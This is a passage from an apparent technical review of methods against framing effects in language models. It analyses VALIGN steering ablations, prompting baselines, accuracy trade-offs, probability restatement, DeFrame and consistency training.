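| Llama | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% | 51% |
| Mistral | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% | 24% |
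| Qwen | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% | 92% |

VALIGN lowers the flip rate for every model and every type of frame, but by widely varying amounts. Under value frames, Llama's rate falls from 39.9 to 12.8 percent, while Mistral's falls only from 36.3 to 31.5. VALIGN also lowers Llama's rate when two frames appear together, from 28.1 to 15.7 percent for value and experiential frames and from 30.6 to 12.8 percent for value and time frames.

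VALIGN changed the average probability shifts much less than the flip rates. Under time frames, Llama's flip rate fell from 30.2 to 13.3 percent, but its mean L1 distance only fell from 0.283 to 0.263. The frames still moved Llama's probabilities almost as far, but changed fewer answers. Apart from Llama under value frames, no reduction in L1 distance exceeded 0.17 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention.

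### What each part contributes

Hwang and colleagues also ran an ablation of VALIGN on Llama, leaving out one part at a time. The table shows those results and those from their separate test of a system prompt.

| Parts in use | Value frames | Time frames | Experiential frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| System prompt only | 32.7% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| System prompt and added value direction | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
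| System prompt and removal of four directions | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Added value direction and removal of four directions | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| All three | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that only the full method reduces flips consistently across all three frames. In the table, however, the system prompt also lowers all three rates, with or without the removal of four directions. The full method's advantage is that it keeps every rate below 14 percent. With the system prompt in place, adding the value direction sharply reduces flips under value frames but more than doubles them under time frames and triples them under experiential frames. Removing the four directions then mostly reverses those increases.

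A simpler method would be enough for time frames. Together, the system prompt and the removal of four directions give a flip rate of 12.5 percent, slightly below the full method's 13.3 percent. For experiential frames, the system prompt alone works best.

The ablations in *Framing Matters* come closest to a causal test, because they change the model's activity and the answers change. But they don't include a control that removes four random directions. When Hwang and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states, Qwen's flip rate under time frames fell from 37.9 to 26.7 percent. A drop in flips therefore doesn't by itself show that an edit targeted the right directions.

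### Does prompting fail?

The abstract of *FRAGILE* claims that prompting a model to rely on its values doesn't reliably suppress framing effects, and that the mechanism must therefore lie deeper than the prompt. The system prompt results don't fit this claim well. Under time frames, Qwen's flip rate is 19.5 percent with either the prompt or VALIGN. The prompt does fail for Mistral, whose overall flip rate falls by less than a percentage point, so it is fair to call the prompt unreliable, but too strong to say that it fails in general.

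The position of the instruction also matters. Hwang and colleagues also tried it at the start and end of the case, and these placements slightly increased the flip rates of Llama and Mistral. Qwen's flip rate still fell, to 26.9 percent with the instruction at the start and 29.3 percent at the end. The poor results for prompting come partly from these weaker positions.

However, they come mainly from two other baselines, one that instructs the model to evaluate the case objectively and one that asks it to reason before deciding. Hwang and colleagues report that both greatly increase framing effects. The table shows flip rates without a remedy and with the instruction to be objective.

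| Frame | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 39.9% → 53.2% | 36.3% → 52.9% | 47.2% → 52.7% |
| Time | 30.2% → 52.7% | 23.0% → 55.1% | 37.9% → 52.9% |
| Experiential | 17.4% → 46.2% | 8.6% → 48.7% | 14.0% → 53.5% |

With the instruction, the rates are all close to half in every frame. Qwen's original rates differ by a factor of more than three, but its new rates are within one percentage point of each other. Step-by-step reasoning gives similar or slightly higher rates, at 58.3 percent overall for Qwen.

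When a question has two equally common answers, two unrelated responses to it disagree half of the time. The simplest explanation for the table is therefore that Hwang and colleagues compared framed answers given under the new instruction with base answers given under the old prompt. Every answer that the instruction changed would then count as a flip, even if the frame had no effect. This would also fit their appendix, where they write that these prompts amplify framing sensitivity "by shifting the base response distribution itself". If both answers came from the same prompt, this shift would affect both and couldn't create flips by itself.

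It would also be strange if telling Qwen to be objective raised its flip rate under experiential frames from 14.0 to 53.5 percent, when telling it to disregard vividness lowers the rate to 11.9 percent.

The reasoning baseline has further problems. The standard prompt includes an instruction not to explain the answer, which contradicts a request for a rationale. Hwang and colleagues also calculate confidence from the first generated token, which would be the start of the rationale rather than the decision. If they didn't change the calculation for this baseline, its probability shifts have no clear meaning.

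A fair comparison would use the same instruction for the base prompt and the framed prompt. It would also reassign the frames, because if the model's first choice changes, the old frame may support the new choice. VALIGN should be tested the same way. If Hwang and colleagues did a separate base run for VALIGN but not for the other methods, the comparison in their main table isn't valid.

### The cost in accuracy

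In two of the sources, each case has a right answer, so it is possible to check whether VALIGN also makes decisions better. On TRIAGE it raises accuracy under every frame tested, by between 0.2 and 8.2 points. Role conflicts are mixed:

| Frame | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 48.1% (−7.9) | 42.1% (−18.8) | 62.4% (+5.6) |
| Time | 50.4% (−14.3) | 62.4% (−0.4) | 71.4% (+16.5) |
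| Experiential | 54.5% (−4.9) | 62.8% (0.0) | 60.2% (+1.2) |

The figures in brackets are changes in percentage points from the framed accuracy without VALIGN. With VALIGN, Mistral's accuracy under value frames is 42.1 percent, so it picks the less urgent duty more often than not. Hwang and colleagues suggest that steering a model toward its own values can conflict with judging obligations. That is plausible, since a model that relies more on fixed priorities may respond less to how urgent each situation is.

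They don't compare these figures with accuracy on the base prompt, so VALIGN could raise accuracy under a frame and still leave the model less accurate than it was with neutral wording and without VALIGN.

VALIGN may also make models less responsive to the case as a whole. With VALIGN, Llama's accuracy on TRIAGE is exactly 50.0 percent under both time and experiential frames. A model that always answered "A" would get this score on a set that contains both orders of the options, and it would never flip. Llama still flips in about 13 percent of cases across the benchmark, so its answers still depend partly on the prompt. But its flip rates under the three frames, which were far apart before VALIGN, are now within a percentage point of each other. All three are also at least 5 points below the rates that paraphrases cause without VALIGN.

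The test with three patients is hard to interpret for a similar reason. VALIGN lowers Llama's flip rate under time frames from 83.6 to 24.2 percent, and every remaining flip is labeled FL. The labels have two meanings in this test, so this could mean either that no remaining flip involves a large shift in probability or that every one moves the choice toward someone who needs help less.

It would help if Hwang and colleagues reported how often the treated model answers "A", how often it flips under paraphrases, and how often it changes its choice when an important fact changes. A good remedy should reduce flips under paraphrases without making the model less responsive to important facts.

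VALIGN also needs access to a model's hidden states, so only the developers of a closed model could use it. Their customers would have to change the prompt instead.

### Restating the probabilities

Changing the prompt works very well against gain-loss framing. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested two remedies on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first is to always state both complementary probabilities. In the startup example, both versions of the prompt would mention the 60 percent chance of a positive outcome and the 40 percent chance of none. The second is to keep the frame but tell the model to work out both probabilities and base its recommendation on them.

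| Prompt | Recommendation changes between frames | Average rise in risk rating under the loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| Instruction to look past the frame | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.010 |

When the prompt states both probabilities, 6.7 percent of answers change between frames, about the same as the 7.1 percent that change when a model gets the same framed prompt again. Stating both probabilities therefore seems to eliminate the framing effect, while the instruction removes only about a third of the changes. The instruction relies on the model to ignore wording that is still in the prompt. Restating the probabilities gives the model nearly the same information in the same form whichever frame the user chose, so there is little framing left to ignore.

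This makes advice consistent, but it doesn't make the wording neutral, because someone still has to decide which probability comes first. If the chance of success always comes first, every user might get advice with the same slight gain frame.

The method works because a program can calculate the chance of failure, 1 − p, from the chance of success, p. All equivalent descriptions therefore turn into the same standard pair, called a normal form.

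Value frames have no such form. A frame that emphasizes benevolence has no single complement among the other nine values, and the same value can support either option. A writer who covered all ten values would still have to choose which to put first and how much space to give each. Experiential frames have a similar problem, because no level of detail is the correct one. A nurse can "visit" a man, "walk up to his door", or do something more specific still. Time frames are a partial exception. A program can replace "right now" and "in the long run" with a number of days or years if the case includes dates, but otherwise it would have to invent the numbers.

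Adding facts may help where no normal form exists. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how framing practices found in 63,926 Chinese news headlines affect models from four families. A headline's framing changed how severe and how misleading the models judged it to be. Giving them the full article substantially reduced the effect on severity. A triage system could similarly receive the patient's measurements along with the paramedic's note. Adding facts wouldn't help with FRAGILE's current value frames, because the framed prompt is supposed to contain all the facts already.

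### Asking for the opposite frame

A model can also write the missing frame itself. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied stereotypes that a question can state in two ways, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". They call the difference in a model's bias between the two versions its framing disparity:

framing disparity = bias under the positive frame − bias under the negative frame

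Their method, also named DeFrame, calls the model four times. The model first answers the question as written. It then rewrites the question in the opposite frame, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its first answer using that guideline.

Lim and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups, bias was on average twice as large under negative frames as under positive ones. DeFrame, a prompting method, reduced the framing disparity by 92 percent and overall bias by 93 percent. Other prompting methods also reduced bias, but on two further benchmarks they often left the disparity in place or made it worse.

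The BBQ result is partly due to the answer format. Lim and colleagues used questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is always "Unknown". A model that learned to say "Unknown" every time would have no bias under either frame, and so no disparity. The only similar option in FRAGILE's forced choice is "tie", which its counting rules may discard.

The improvement was smaller when models wrote free responses to prompts about stereotypes. DeFrame reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful responses from 4.7 to 1.7 percent and the disparity between frames from 3.1 to 1.7 points. These figures imply that harmful responses became less common under both frames, but went from about twice as common under positive frames to nearly three times as common.

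An ablation on the same model tested whether writing the opposite frame reduces the disparity more than revision and a guideline alone. For questions about disability, the disparity was 12.3 points without a remedy, 3.4 with revision and a guideline, and 0.2 when the model also wrote the opposite frame. For questions about gender, it was 3.9 points without a remedy, 5.1 with revision alone, 2.8 with revision and a guideline, and 2.5 when the model also wrote the opposite frame.

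A version for FRAGILE would have the model retell each case in favor of the other option before deciding, which doesn't require a normal form. But the model would have to keep the facts the same, and the models that wrote FRAGILE's value frames didn't always do so.

### Training for consistency

The methods so far all change a prompt or a model's activity each time it answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to give the same answer to different versions of a question. The training doesn't require correct answers, because it uses the model's own most common answer across the versions as the target.

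Suppose a model answers a question in ten formats and says "yes" in seven of them. "Yes" becomes the target for all ten. For V formats, the training loss is

loss = −(1/V) × [log P₁(yes) + log P₂(yes) + … + log P_V(yes)]

where P₁ is the probability of "yes" in the first format, and so on. Training lowers this loss by raising the probabilities. A format with a probability of 90 percent adds 0.11 to the sum inside the average, while one with 40 percent adds 0.92, so the dissenting formats get the strongest push. If no answer has more than half of the votes, the method skips the question.

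A second part of the loss pulls the remaining formats toward the average response of the most confident formats in the majority. It adds little, since training on the majority vote alone improves consistency by about the same amount.

Hejabi and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen formats get the same answer. For a question with seven votes against three, this is

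(7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 53 percent

Across 11 sets of language tasks, training raised the average consistency of Qwen2.5-3B from 66.9 to 78.5 percent. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that counts both missed and false answers, also rose by 8.9 points. Llama-3.2-3B had similar gains. Models trained on one task usually became more consistent on others too, and the benefit extended to formats they hadn't seen in training.

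The method can also make mistakes more consistent. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's F1 score was only 11.5 before training. Afterward, its answers agreed with each other slightly more often, but its F1 score fell to 10.0. Training had reinforced majority answers that were often wrong.

The formats in these tests put the same question into different templates, so the results don't show that training would help against frames that change the emphasis. Researchers could use framed versions of a case as the formats, but they would need an equal number of versions favoring each option. In FRAGILE, every frame opposes the model's first choice, so a majority vote over those versions could train the model to follow the frames. In a dilemma with no right answer, the majority vote only shows which way the model usually leans, so training on it would make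 a weak preference firm without any new reason.
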